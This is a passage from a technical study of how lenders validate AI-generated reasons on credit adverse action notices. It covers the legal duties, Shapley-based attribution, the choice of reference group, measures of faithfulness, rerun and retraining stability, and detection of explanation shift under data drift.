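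According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data that the algorithm used made it harder for people to spot incorrect inputs but helped them challenge flawed decision logic. Such an explanation may help a rejected applicant argue that the lender weighed her income unreasonably, yet make it harder for her to notice that her income was recorded wrongly. A validator therefore needs to test explanations with both types of error.

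These findings suggest that asking recipients whether an explanation was clear is a poor test of understanding, even if it is the easiest. A better test is to plant known errors in sample cases and count how many people find them. The FCA researchers likewise recommend testing people's decisions in the relevant context instead of relying on their reported attitudes. They also caution that the effect of additional information depends on that context, so a result from one kind of notice may not apply to another.

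### The Bank for International Settlements on limited explainability

The EU and UK rules start from what a customer needs to know. *Managing Explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), considers what a supervisor needs. It found that existing model-risk guidelines seldom mention explainability by name, although it is implicit in their provisions on documentation, validation and independent review. Those provisions may be hard to meet with complex AI models, especially models from outside vendors.

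The paper recognises that post-hoc methods have their own shortcomings, including instability. It proposes accepting a trade-off in which supervisors might allow a model with limited explainability if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. Supervisors could also restrict the use of such models in calculating regulatory capital.

That compromise makes sense for a bank's internal risks, where losses fall mainly on the bank and a supervisor can demand more capital. It works poorly for adverse action notices, because under Regulation B better predictions do not excuse an inaccurate reason, and a capital buffer does not help the applicant. A lender could reasonably use a less explainable model to forecast losses across its portfolio but not to refuse individual applicants.

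### From duties to tests

None of the texts on notices to individuals explicitly requires an explanation to be robust. The case for testing robustness therefore relies on inference, which is much stronger for some failures than for others.

The inference is strongest when a provider explains decisions with a substitute model, as in the fairwashing attack that Noppel and Wressnegger describe. Reasons taken from a model that did not make the decision match the factors actually scored only by coincidence. The validator hardly needs the inference here, because the accuracy rules in Regulation B and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* apply directly.

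The case is also strong when an explanation changes on a rerun. Suppose a lender runs LIME twice on the same application and model, and utilisation is a principal reason in the first run but absent from the second. The same method has then produced two incompatible explanations of one decision. Regulation B allows different methods, but it is hard to see how a lender could certify either notice as accurate when chance determined which one it sent.

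Changes in the reference data are harder to classify as a fault, and they are not a breach in themselves. The CFPB allows creditors to calculate average scores either when they develop a scoring system or while they use it. A lender may therefore keep its original averages or update them as its applicants change, even if the same file would then produce different reasons. A validator should still measure the effect and ask the lender to set its policy in advance, since a lender that could choose the averages afterwards could also choose the reasons.

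The law offers the least support for requiring that explanations stay stable under small changes to the input, and that advice remain valid after the model is retrained. No legal text discussed here requires two nearly identical applicants to receive the same reasons. The duties to explain also concern a decision already made. On a natural reading of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a counterfactual that was correct for the model in use at the time of the decision is sufficient, even if the lender replaces the model a month later. Applicants who spend that month paying down their credit cards have a strong interest in advice that lasts, and a lender may decide to promise it, but a validator should present it as good practice rather than a legal requirement.

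None of these texts sets a numerical pass mark either. The validator has to propose one before seeing the results, and the lender has to defend it. A limit on the share of notices whose principal reasons change is easier to defend than a limit on the average change in attributions, because it is based on how many people would have received a different letter.

The table sets out the six properties. The entries on GDPR rights assume a decision that falls under Article 22.

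| Property | Source of the duty | Explicit or inferred | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Regulation B: describe the factors actually scored and omit no principal reason. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: explain the principles actually applied | Explicit in both | Reset each stated factor in the deployed model and measure the change in score. Search for unstated factors with larger effects |
| Specific | Regulation B: give specific reasons. AI Act, Article 86: explain the main elements of the decision | Explicit in the US; inferred in the EU | Trace every phrase in a notice to one input or a declared group of inputs, and reject phrases that could cover several unrelated ones |
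| Understandable | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: intelligible. Consumer Credit Directive: clear and comprehensible. AI Act: clear and meaningful | Explicit in the EU; weakly inferred in the US, where the name of a factor is enough | Give notices to ordinary borrowers and score their answers to questions about the decision |
| Contestable | GDPR, Article 22, and Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8): rights to challenge or seek review | The rights are explicit; a duty to make errors detectable is inferred | Plant wrong inputs and flawed logic in sample cases, and count how many of each kind recipients find |
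| Reproducible | No direct source | Inferred from the accuracy rules | Rerun the method on the same case and model with new random draws, and report the share of notices whose reasons change |
| Auditable | Regulation B: retain application records. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: submit disputed trade secrets to an authority or court | Retention and submission are explicit; the ability to regenerate an explanation is inferred | Ask an independent team to recreate past notices from the stored records alone |

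## Choosing an explanation method and checking it on stable data

Before testing explanations against new data or altered inputs, a validator needs to know how much they vary when the data and inputs stay the same. A lender's choices of model type, reference data and faithfulness measure can each change the reasons on a notice, even if the applicant's file does not change.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc methods

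A lender can avoid post-hoc explanation by using a model that people can read directly, such as a scorecard. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her central argument is that a simpler explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

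Rudin also denied that interpretable models are usually less accurate when the inputs are structured and meaningful, as they are in a credit file. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, which can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A short list of rules using only age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest in Florida data about as well as COMPAS, and anyone can apply those rules by hand. Rudin concluded that institutions should not use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

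Zest AI's *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025) disagrees, arguing that interpretable models are less accurate and still hard to understand without a computer, and that Shapley-based methods do not approximate the model at all. Zest AI sells credit models and explanation software, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but its last point is partly right because Rudin's 90% argument applies most directly to a proxy, a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Some lenders tried proxies early on. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions with large banks, practitioners now widely recognise that proxies are too inaccurate for adverse action notices.

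An exact Shapley value comes from querying the deployed model itself, so it has no error from imitating the model, but it still omits much of the model's behaviour. The hypothetical lender's model produced four scores, one for each combination of income and utilisation, and these cannot be reconstructed from the two attributions of −20 and −30. Rudin's objection therefore still applies in a weaker form, because the attributions are correct but do not fully explain how the model works.

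The online textbook *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* summarises practitioners' more pragmatic reply that more accurate models reduce losses and that regulators accept post-hoc explanations the lender has validated. This argument is stronger when the gain in accuracy is larger.

Researchers usually measure that gain by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues, who compared 41 classifiers on several credit datasets and found that ensembles gained 3 to 5 AUC points, meaning they ranked three to five more of every 100 such pairs correctly. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Alonso and Carbo in which random forests and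 XGBoost, a program for building ensembles of decision trees, consistently beat the other models.

These comparisons show what a lender gives up by keeping a traditional model such as logistic regression, but a lender that wants interpretability may give up less, because some newer interpretable models are more flexible. The explainable boosting machine, developed by Microsoft Research, learns a separate curve for each input and adds the results. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of XGBoost, though not specifically for credit data. Penalised logistic tree regression, a hybrid model, uses decision trees to find useful thresholds and combinations, then enters them as terms in a logistic regression. Rudin's group built an additive model for a lending dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO and reported that it was as accurate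 as neural networks.

Choosing a good interpretable model therefore probably lowers accuracy by less than 3 to 5 points. A lender can measure the difference by training an interpretable model and an opaque one on its own data, and a validator should ask for the result. If the difference is close to zero, the opaque model is hard to justify.

Some lenders compromise by constraining a complex model. They usually require monotonicity, so that, for example, predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) compared two neural networks on simulated credit card data. On held-out cases, the unconstrained network had an AUC of 0.787 and the monotone one 0.797, so the constraint did not reduce predictive performance in this comparison.

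Constraints also prevent absurd explanations. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) applied SHAP to constrained and unconstrained models and reported that the unconstrained ones gave consumers nonsensical explanations in every comparison. If a model has learned from noise that a second missed payment lowers risk, a faithful notice could list too few missed payments as a reason for the decision. The fault is then in the model, and replacing SHAP with another method would only hide it.

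Nair and colleagues go further and object to models whose predictions jump at a threshold. A single decision tree assigns the same risk to everyone in a branch, so two applicants on either side of a threshold have the same difference in predicted risk however close together they are. Nair and colleagues see no way to justify such a rule to an applicant. Combining many trees in an ensemble makes the jumps smaller but does not remove them.

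An interpretable model does not settle every question about reasons. In an additive model, where the score is $f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_K(x_K)$, the contribution of input $k$ to the difference between a declined applicant $x^D$ and a reference $x^A$ is simply

$$E_k = g_k(x^D_k) - g_k(x^A_k).$$

With a scorecard, there is no interaction to divide up and nothing to estimate, but the explanation still depends on $x^A$. A lender using a scorecard therefore faces the same choice of reference data as a lender using a neural network.

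### The Wells Fargo procedure for selecting reasons

Nair and colleagues worked in model risk at Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on their procedure. The procedure starts with a reference profile that the model would approve. The lender converts the predicted default probabilities for the applicant and the reference profile to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and takes the difference. It then divides this difference among the inputs with Baseline Shapley, the version of the Shapley value that uses a single reference case, as in the hypothetical lender's original calculation. The lender gives the inputs with the largest adverse contributions as its reasons.

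Credit files contain many overlapping measures, so the procedure also lets the lender treat correlated inputs as one factor and switch them together. Switching one measure of debt without the others can create a record unlike any in the training data, and the model's predictions for such records are unreliable. Grouping inputs also changes which reasons appear.

Nair and colleagues demonstrate this with ten inputs and 50,000 simulated customers. One declined applicant has a predicted default probability of 86%, compared with 1.6% for the reference. The table gives the main contributions in log-odds.

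| Input | Contribution as a separate input | Contribution after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30 or more days late | 1.85 | Delinquency: 4.48 |
| Total amount past due | 1.71 | (included above) |
| Recent accounts seriously late | 0.98 | (included above) |
| Age of credit history | 1.57 | 1.79 |

With separate inputs, a two-reason notice would list late accounts and the amount past due, which are nearly the same information. Grouping them as delinquency makes the notice more informative for this applicant, because the second reason can then be the age of the credit history. Grouping too broadly makes a notice less informative, because it can hide a specific factor behind a vague phrase.

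The lender also has to decide whether to group inputs before or after calculating their contributions. Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* says the company computes SHAP values for individual inputs first, then combines them into predefined components and ranks those. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, note that the two orders do not generally give the same numbers. Suppose an applicant loses 30 points only because three problems occur together, and the lender regards two of them as a single factor. If the lender groups the pair after the calculation, each problem gets 10 points, so the pair gets 20. If the lender groups the pair before the calculation, there are only two factors and each gets 15. A validator should check which calculation the software performs, since both produce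 a plausible ranked list.

### How the choice of reference data changes the leading reason

Nair and colleagues do not prescribe a reference profile. They describe using very favourable values as common practice, but suggest that percentiles such as the median would be more reasonable. They also consider the approved profile closest to the applicant, and the closest approved profile she could reach by changing only what she can control. Their procedure produces an answer for any of these.

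The hypothetical lender example shows how much an explanation can depend on the choice of comparison group. The table compares the rejected applicant (income 30,000 dollars, utilisation 90%) with the average profile of each of three invented groups, using the same model and Shapley calculation each time.

| Comparison group | Income | Utilisation | Score | Points lost to income | Points lost to utilisation |
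|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45,000 | 66% | 52.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| Strong applicants | 70,000 | 10% | 80.0 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| Applicants who barely passed | 40,000 | 50% | 55.0 | 11.7 | 23.3 |

Income is the leading reason when she is compared with all applicants or with strong applicants. When she is compared with those who barely passed, utilisation leads by two to one, because they also have modest incomes and differ from her mainly in how much of their credit they use.

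FinRegLab reports that many SHAP programs use a random sample of the model's development data as the comparison group unless the lender chooses another. Many lenders instead use approved applicants, since the notice has to explain a refusal, while others use all applicants. The CFPB's two example methods allow comparison with the average for either all applicants or those near the passing score. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns against treating those examples as a formal definition of a principal reason, because that would impose a misleading precision on an ambiguous term.

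Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect within the narrowest of these groups, applicants who had barely passed. They simulated five populations of 300,000 credit records, trained an XGBoost model on part of each, and set a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20%. For 400 refused applicants in each population, they broke down the gap in log-odds between the applicant and 50 people just inside the cut-off. They drew the 50 at random in one version and picked the 50 most similar to the applicant in the other, judging similarity by how often the model's trees sorted two records into the same final branch.

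Switching between two reference groups of barely approved people changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults, while keeping the same reference records, changed it for only about 7%. The choice of reference group therefore changed the leading reason more than four times as often as the model's errors did. This result comes from a simulation with a well-fitted model, and the difference would be smaller for a lender with a poorer model.

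One applicant in the simulation had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000.

| | Random near-passing group | Similar near-passing group |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an account 30 or more days late | 54% | 100% |
| Average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of credit history length | 0.40 | 0.00 |
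| Total gap in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group used as much of its credit as the applicant did, so utilisation could not explain why the group passed and the applicant failed. The similar group also had late payments, so utilisation was the main difference. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

With the random group, a two-reason notice would also have listed the length of the applicant's credit history, although the oldest account was more than 24 years old. The attribution is correct because the simulation deliberately makes young files less risky when utilisation is high, so an old file counts against this applicant. Still, no applicant could make sense of such a notice, and a validator who checked only the arithmetic would miss the problem.

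Sudjianto and Burakov propose another quantity that does not require a group of approved applicants. Conditional weight of evidence measures how far one characteristic changes the log-odds of default once the rest of the record is known:

$$W_j(x) = \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid x) - \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid x_{-j}),$$

where $Y=1$ means default and $x_{-j}$ is the record without characteristic $j$. If people with the same remaining record default 10% of the time, and adding the applicant's card usage raises the estimate to 20%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4. That is a factor of 2.25, or 0.81 in log-odds.

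For the applicant in the table, the true values are 2.01 for delinquency, 1.05 for revolving credit and 0.04 for the length of the credit history. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that these numbers are not themselves adverse action reasons, because they measure what a characteristic reveals about default, not how the model scored the person. They could still serve as a cross-check. By that check, delinquency and revolving credit would probably belong on the notice, and the length of the credit history would not. Real lenders don't know the true values and would have to estimate them. The best estimates in the simulation had typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18 and relied on an accurate model.

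Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference for an adverse action notice should lie close to the cut-off. The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and the applicant wants to know where she fell short of qualifying, not how she differs from an ideal customer. By this standard the reference in the Wells Fargo illustration is too favourable, since its default probability is 1.6% and the cut-off is 25%. Nair and colleagues had anticipated some difficulties with a closer reference, because the cut-off boundary is itself estimated and a reference that differs for each applicant is hard to explain to many customers.

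The argument for a reference group near the cut-off seems persuasive, but it does not settle which group to use, since both groups in the simulation had barely passed. A validator can recompute the reasons for a sample of refusals with another defensible group. The share of notices that change shows how far the lender's reasons depend on the choice of group. Where there is room, the notice can include the leading factors from both calculations. The chosen group also needs monitoring, since it can go out of date or a provider can select it to mislead.

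### Three measures of faithfulness that disagree

A lender that has settled its model and reference data still needs a way to tell whether the resulting reasons are faithful. Infidelity checks an attribution's numbers against the changes in score that they predict. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness check only the set of factors that the explanation names. Let $s(x)$ be a score that rises with the case for refusal, and let $R$ be the set of named factors. Then

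$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

The record $x^{R}$ keeps the applicant's values for the named factors and takes reference values for everything else. The record $x^{\setminus R}$ does the reverse. A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, meaning that the named factors alone nearly reproduce the refusal, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that removing them weakens the case for refusal.

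Shanklin and colleagues use an example with four adverse factors and a score of 20 to show that any two of these measures can conflict. Resetting one factor at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each of the three explanations consists of a number for every factor and a list of the two factors with the largest numbers. The infidelity column is based on resetting one factor at a time.

| Attribution to factors 1 to 4 | Factors named | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
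|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 exactly predicts the effect of resetting any one factor, so its infidelity is zero. But it has the worst sufficiency, because the two factors it highlights produce a score of only 1 when they are the only problems. Factor 1 has a large effect only in combination with factors that this explanation leaves out. The model is ordinary in that adding a problem never lowers the score.

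In a second example from Shanklin and colleagues, a credit applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation, late payments and many recent inquiries. The short history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, so history and utilisation get 2 each. A two-reason notice therefore lists late payments and inquiries.

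Yet correcting either the short history or the high utilisation would remove the whole joint effect and lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. Either correction would divide the odds by about 55, while correcting late payments would divide them by about 20. If a credit bureau had misreported the applicant's utilisation, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

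The two measures give different results on whether the notice is bad. The total effect of all four problems is 9.5, which readers can use to calculate both measures for any pair of reasons.

| Reasons on the notice | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Short history and utilisation | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Utilisation and late payments | 6.5 | 7.0 |

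The Shapley notice has the best sufficiency of any pair. Utilisation and late payments have the best comprehensiveness, because correcting those two would lower the applicant's risk the most. A lender could cite either result as proof that its notices are faithful.

A lender that ranks factors by the effect of correcting each one alone gives no credit to either factor in an either-or penalty, such as the earlier 30-point deduction for high utilisation or high card debt. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of a notice are in some cases a reason against the Shapley ranking, but that they don't determine what rule should replace it.

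They also show that the Wells Fargo procedure contains a measure of faithfulness of its own. For notices that name $k$ factors, choosing the largest Baseline Shapley values is equivalent to choosing the notice $N$ that maximises

$$\operatorname{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right),$$

where $D$ is a randomly chosen group of factors to reset, with probabilities that follow from the Shapley formula. A notice does well if the score falls most when $D$ contains many of the factors it names. This equivalence has an awkward consequence for validation. A lender that selects reasons by Shapley values and then tests them with this correlation will always get the best possible result, because it has used the same criterion twice.

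The validator can reset each factor individually and flag refusal notices where an unnamed factor lowers the score more than any named one. This would catch the notice that omits utilisation. To catch either-or penalties, the validator also has to reset related factors together. Some flagged notices will be defensible, but the lender should have to explain why. The share of flagged notices is more informative than an average faithfulness score.

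### Tests of the explanation tools that lenders use

The choice of tool depends partly on the model. FinRegLab reports that lenders often explain XGBoost models with a version of TreeSHAP that compares each applicant with an explicit reference group, because research suggests it is more accurate than faster default settings. For neural networks, lenders tend to use integrated gradients. Some lenders have begun to use Owen values, which extend Shapley values to grouped inputs.

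Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to the methods' different assumptions about what an absent input means and which cases count as nearby. A lender therefore cannot treat the methods as interchangeable, although their disagreement does not prove that one of them is wrong.

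FinRegLab worked with economists at Stanford to test explanation tools on credit models. The researchers changed the inputs that each tool identified as important for a consumer and measured how far and in which direction the consumer's score moved. They assessed fidelity, consistency and usability across several types of model. Only some tools reliably identified the inputs that mattered to individual predictions. Many of the tools that used SHAP performed well.

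These results support using SHAP for adverse action notices. However, changing the named inputs and watching the score is similar to testing comprehensiveness, and a tool that does well on that test may not do well on sufficiency. FinRegLab also notes that even widely used tools have many settings that do not suit every model. The evidence also comes partly from interested parties, since banks helped develop the framework, but the framework rejects proxy models and criticises some tools, which suggests that it is more than a defence of existing practice.

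### Variation between repeated runs

When reasons change between two runs, a validator needs to know the cause. The explanation method may have drawn new random samples, the software may have selected a new reference sample, or the lender may have retrained the model with a different random seed. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to vary them one at a time.

With a fixed model and fixed reference data, an exact method should return the same attribution every time. Sudjianto and Burakov could calculate exact values because they grouped the inputs into six factors, which requires only 64 model evaluations per reference case. LIME and Kernel SHAP usually sample, so their output varies unless the lender fixes the random seed. Fixing the seed makes a notice reproducible but no more accurate, because it only selects one of the possible outputs. A validator should rerun the method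 with many seeds even if the lender uses only one in production.

Redrawing the reference sample adds noise even to an exact method. Suppose late payments contribute 0.10 more to a refusal than utilisation does, on average across all suitable reference cases, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.80 across cases. With 50 reference cases, the average has a standard error of $0.80/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.11$, and the two reasons will appear in the wrong order in about 19% of draws. With 1,000 cases, the standard error falls to about 0.025 and the order is almost always right. Using a larger sample is a small burden compared with sending wrong notices. A larger sample does not help if the true average difference is zero, in which case the notice should treat the two factors as tied.

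Retraining is harder to control. Lin and Wang (2025) studied it in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, using a public dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts from 2005, of which 22% defaulted the following month. They converted each category into a separate yes-or-no input, for a total of 79 inputs, and trained 100 XGBoost models with identical settings but different random seeds. The models performed almost equally well, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781.

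For each model, Lin and Wang added up the absolute SHAP values of each input over all accounts and ranked the inputs. They measured agreement among the 100 rankings with Kendall's $W$, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings:

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of models, $n$ is the number of inputs, and $S$ is the sum of squared differences between each input's total rank and the average total. The result was 0.9775, which looks like near-perfect stability.

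The pattern is more uneven for individual inputs. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. A two-month payment delay in September, the latest month, ranked second in 93. The size of the August payment ranked fifth on average, ranging from fourth to ninth. The input for revolving credit use in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. An eight-month payment delay in April ranked last in every model.

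The stable rankings at the bottom of the list probably inflate the overall figure. Only two of the 30,000 accounts had an eight-month delay in April, so that input was almost certain to rank there, and several other inputs were almost as rare. The middle of the list may be unstable because customers who use revolving credit in one month tend to do so in the next, so each model can rely on a different month and predict equally well. Grouping the monthly inputs might remove much of this variation, though Lin and Wang did not test that for individual explanations.

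Lin and Wang advise lenders to give inputs with unstable ranks extra scrutiny before using them in an adverse action notice. The warning is sensible, but their rankings describe the whole portfolio, while a notice concerns one person. An eight-month delay ranks last because almost nobody has one, yet it could be the decisive reason for refusing somebody who does. An input that consistently ranks first overall may be irrelevant to a particular refusal. The study also changed the model each time, so it does not show how much SHAP varies when a lender reruns it on the same model.

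Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation is closer to what a notice requires because it records the leading reason for each refused applicant. They rebuilt the model with two other boosted-tree programs, LightGBM and CatBoost, and kept the applicants and reference records the same.

| What changed | Refused applicants whose leading reason changed |
|---|---|
| XGBoost replaced by LightGBM | 3–5% |
| XGBoost replaced by CatBoost | 4–6% |
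| Trained model replaced by the true formula | about 7% |
| Random near-passing group replaced by a similar one | 32% |

Even at the small percentages, a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year would send several thousand of them a different leading reason if it switched to an equally accurate program. Each set of notices could be faithful to its own model, so this variation doesn't prove an error, and FinRegLab considers some variation normal even with the best tools. Because this variation occurs with no shift in the data, a validator should measure it for the lender's own model before running any stress test. If 5% of leading reasons change when the lender retrains on the same data with a new seed, a 6% change after retraining on next year's data is little evidence that the shift has affected the explanations.

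## Testing explanations when the data shift

Retraining a model on the same data changes the reasons given to some applicants. A validator therefore has to change one thing at a time to separate the effect of a data shift from this variation. The validator first splits the data by time, identifies the kind of shift, and runs the original model unchanged on each later period, measuring the stability and faithfulness of its explanations separately. The validator then repeats the measurements with a retrained model. Starting with the retrained model would change the model and the data together, so the validator couldn't tell which had changed the explanations.

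### Splitting the data by time

A random split puts cases from every period into both the training and the test data, which hides any shift between periods. A time split trains on earlier cases and tests on later ones. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026), a prototype system for supporting credit decisions, used a time split on 1.3 million loans from the US platform Lending Club, with loans issued between 2007 and 2016 for training, 2017 for validation and 2018 for the final test. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of a set of payment transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive periods of 59,054 transactions each.

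The lender should use only data from the training period for anything it computes, including the values it uses to fill gaps in an applicant's file. In the first round of testing, the reference data should also come only from that period.

Credit data are also harder to test on because a loan's outcome may take years to appear. Tiwari kept only loans that had been repaid or written off, in a file that ends in 2018. Loans issued that year had little time for either to happen, so the test set probably contains too many borrowers who repaid early or defaulted quickly. The test set has 56,311 loans, compared with 169,300 for 2017. A validator can avoid this problem by observing every loan for the same length of time, for example by counting defaults within 12 months of issue.

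### Identifying the kind of shift

Covariate shift is the easiest kind to measure because it requires no outcomes. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts an input's values into bins and compares each bin's share of cases in training, $p_i$, with its later share, $q_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

If the share of applicants with high utilisation rises from 20% to 45%, the index is about 0.30. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) treats values above 0.25 as meaningful drift. In the Lending Club data, the index for utilisation rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018.

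Significance tests are less useful with large samples because even very small shifts are significant. Ozechi found significant shifts in 54% to 70% of the 376 inputs, depending on the period. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and with this many transactions a gap of only about 0.6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. The largest gap in each period ranged from 16 to 23 points, which is much better evidence of a real shift.

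Detecting concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, requires outcome data. Ozechi trained one classifier to tell training-period transactions from later ones using the inputs, and another using the inputs and the fraud label. If the relation between inputs and fraud had changed, adding the label should have helped, but accuracy stayed between 68% and 70%. This is a weak test, since the label is one column beside 376 others and fewer than 5% of transactions are fraudulent. A random forest trained to predict fraud gave more reassuring evidence, as its AUC fell by at most 0.004 in the later periods.

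A lender can run such tests only on people it approved, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It may therefore miss concept drift among refused applicants, the people who receive the notices.

### A shift that leaves the predictions unchanged

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, use a small model, $f = x_1 + x_2$, to show that monitoring predictions can miss a change in the inputs. In the training data, $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two inputs swap ranges, but the predictions keep exactly the same distribution between 1 and 3.

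In this model, each input's SHAP value is the input's value minus its average in the reference data. The table gives the averages before and after the swap. The last row adds a case where the lender has replaced the reference data with data from recent applicants.

| Data explained | Reference data | Average prediction | Average attribution of $x_1$ | Average attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
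| Training | Training | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| New | Training | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| New | New | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a lender gives each applicant $x_1$ points for income and $x_2$ points for length of credit history. Its applicants now have higher incomes but shorter credit histories than before. The lender's scores and approval rate have not changed, but applicants now earn more of their points from income and fewer from credit history.

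Refreshing the reference data returns the attributions to their original distribution and removes the evidence of a shift. A validator who refreshed the reference data before each comparison would conclude that no shift had occurred.

Refreshing the comparison data can also reverse the reasons on a notice, even when the applicant's file, the model and the score stay the same. For example, an applicant might have one point for income and one for credit history, for a score of 2. Compared with the training data, her attributions are +0.5 for income and −0.5 for history, so her short history counts against her. Compared with the new data, they are −0.5 and +0.5, so her income counts against her instead.

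### Detecting explanation shift

Mougan and colleagues define explanation shift as the statistical distance between a model's attributions on training data and its attributions on new data:

$$d\big(\mathcal{S}(f, D^{\text{train}}),\; \mathcal{S}(f, D^{\text{new}})\big).$$

Their detector computes attributions for held-out cases from the training period and for new cases. It then trains a second classifier to predict each case's period from its attributions. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, so the attributions have not detectably changed. In the swap example, the AUC would be 1 because the two sets of attributions do not overlap, while a classifier given only the predictions would score 0.5. If the second classifier is linear, its coefficients indicate which inputs are responsible for any change.

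A change in the distribution of predictions always produces an explanation shift, because the attributions sum to the prediction minus a constant. But an explanation shift can also occur when the distribution of predictions stays the same, as the swap shows.

Monitoring each input separately would have caught the swap, but it can miss a change in how inputs relate to each other. In another experiment, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on the product of two independent inputs, then gave the inputs a correlation of 0.2. Each input kept its own distribution, and tests on 50,000 cases found no change in either input, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. Tests on the attributions did detect the shift, with p-values below $10^{-147}$. In theory, each input's attribution is half the product, so the correlation raises its average from 0 to 0.1.

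Input monitoring can also flag a shift that has no effect on the model. When the researchers changed the distribution of an input unrelated to the outcome, the model's predictions and attributions did not change.

The method has a clear advantage over prediction monitoring only when changes cancel out in the predictions or when someone needs to find which input is responsible. It cannot detect concept drift, because it does not use outcomes.

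The detector can also compare groups within one period. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the approach, tests whether attributions have the same distribution in different protected groups. A lender could use this test to find that it refuses two groups at the same rate but for different reasons.

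### Tracing a change in the approval rate

When the average prediction moves, a lender will want to know which change among its applicants was responsible. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), a method from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, applies Shapley values to this question. The "players" are the proportions of people who take each branch of a decision tree, and the payoff is the change in the average prediction.

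Suppose a model approves 20% of unemployed applicants, 50% of employed applicants earning under $50,000, and 90% of other employed applicants. From one year to the next, the employed share of applicants rises from 80% to 90%, and the share of employed applicants earning under $50,000 falls from 50% to 25%. The approval rate rises from 60% to 74%. The change in employment would add 5 points if incomes stayed the same and 6 if incomes had already changed, so its contribution is the average, 5.5 points. The same calculation gives 8.5 points for the change in incomes, and the two contributions add up to the full 14-point rise.

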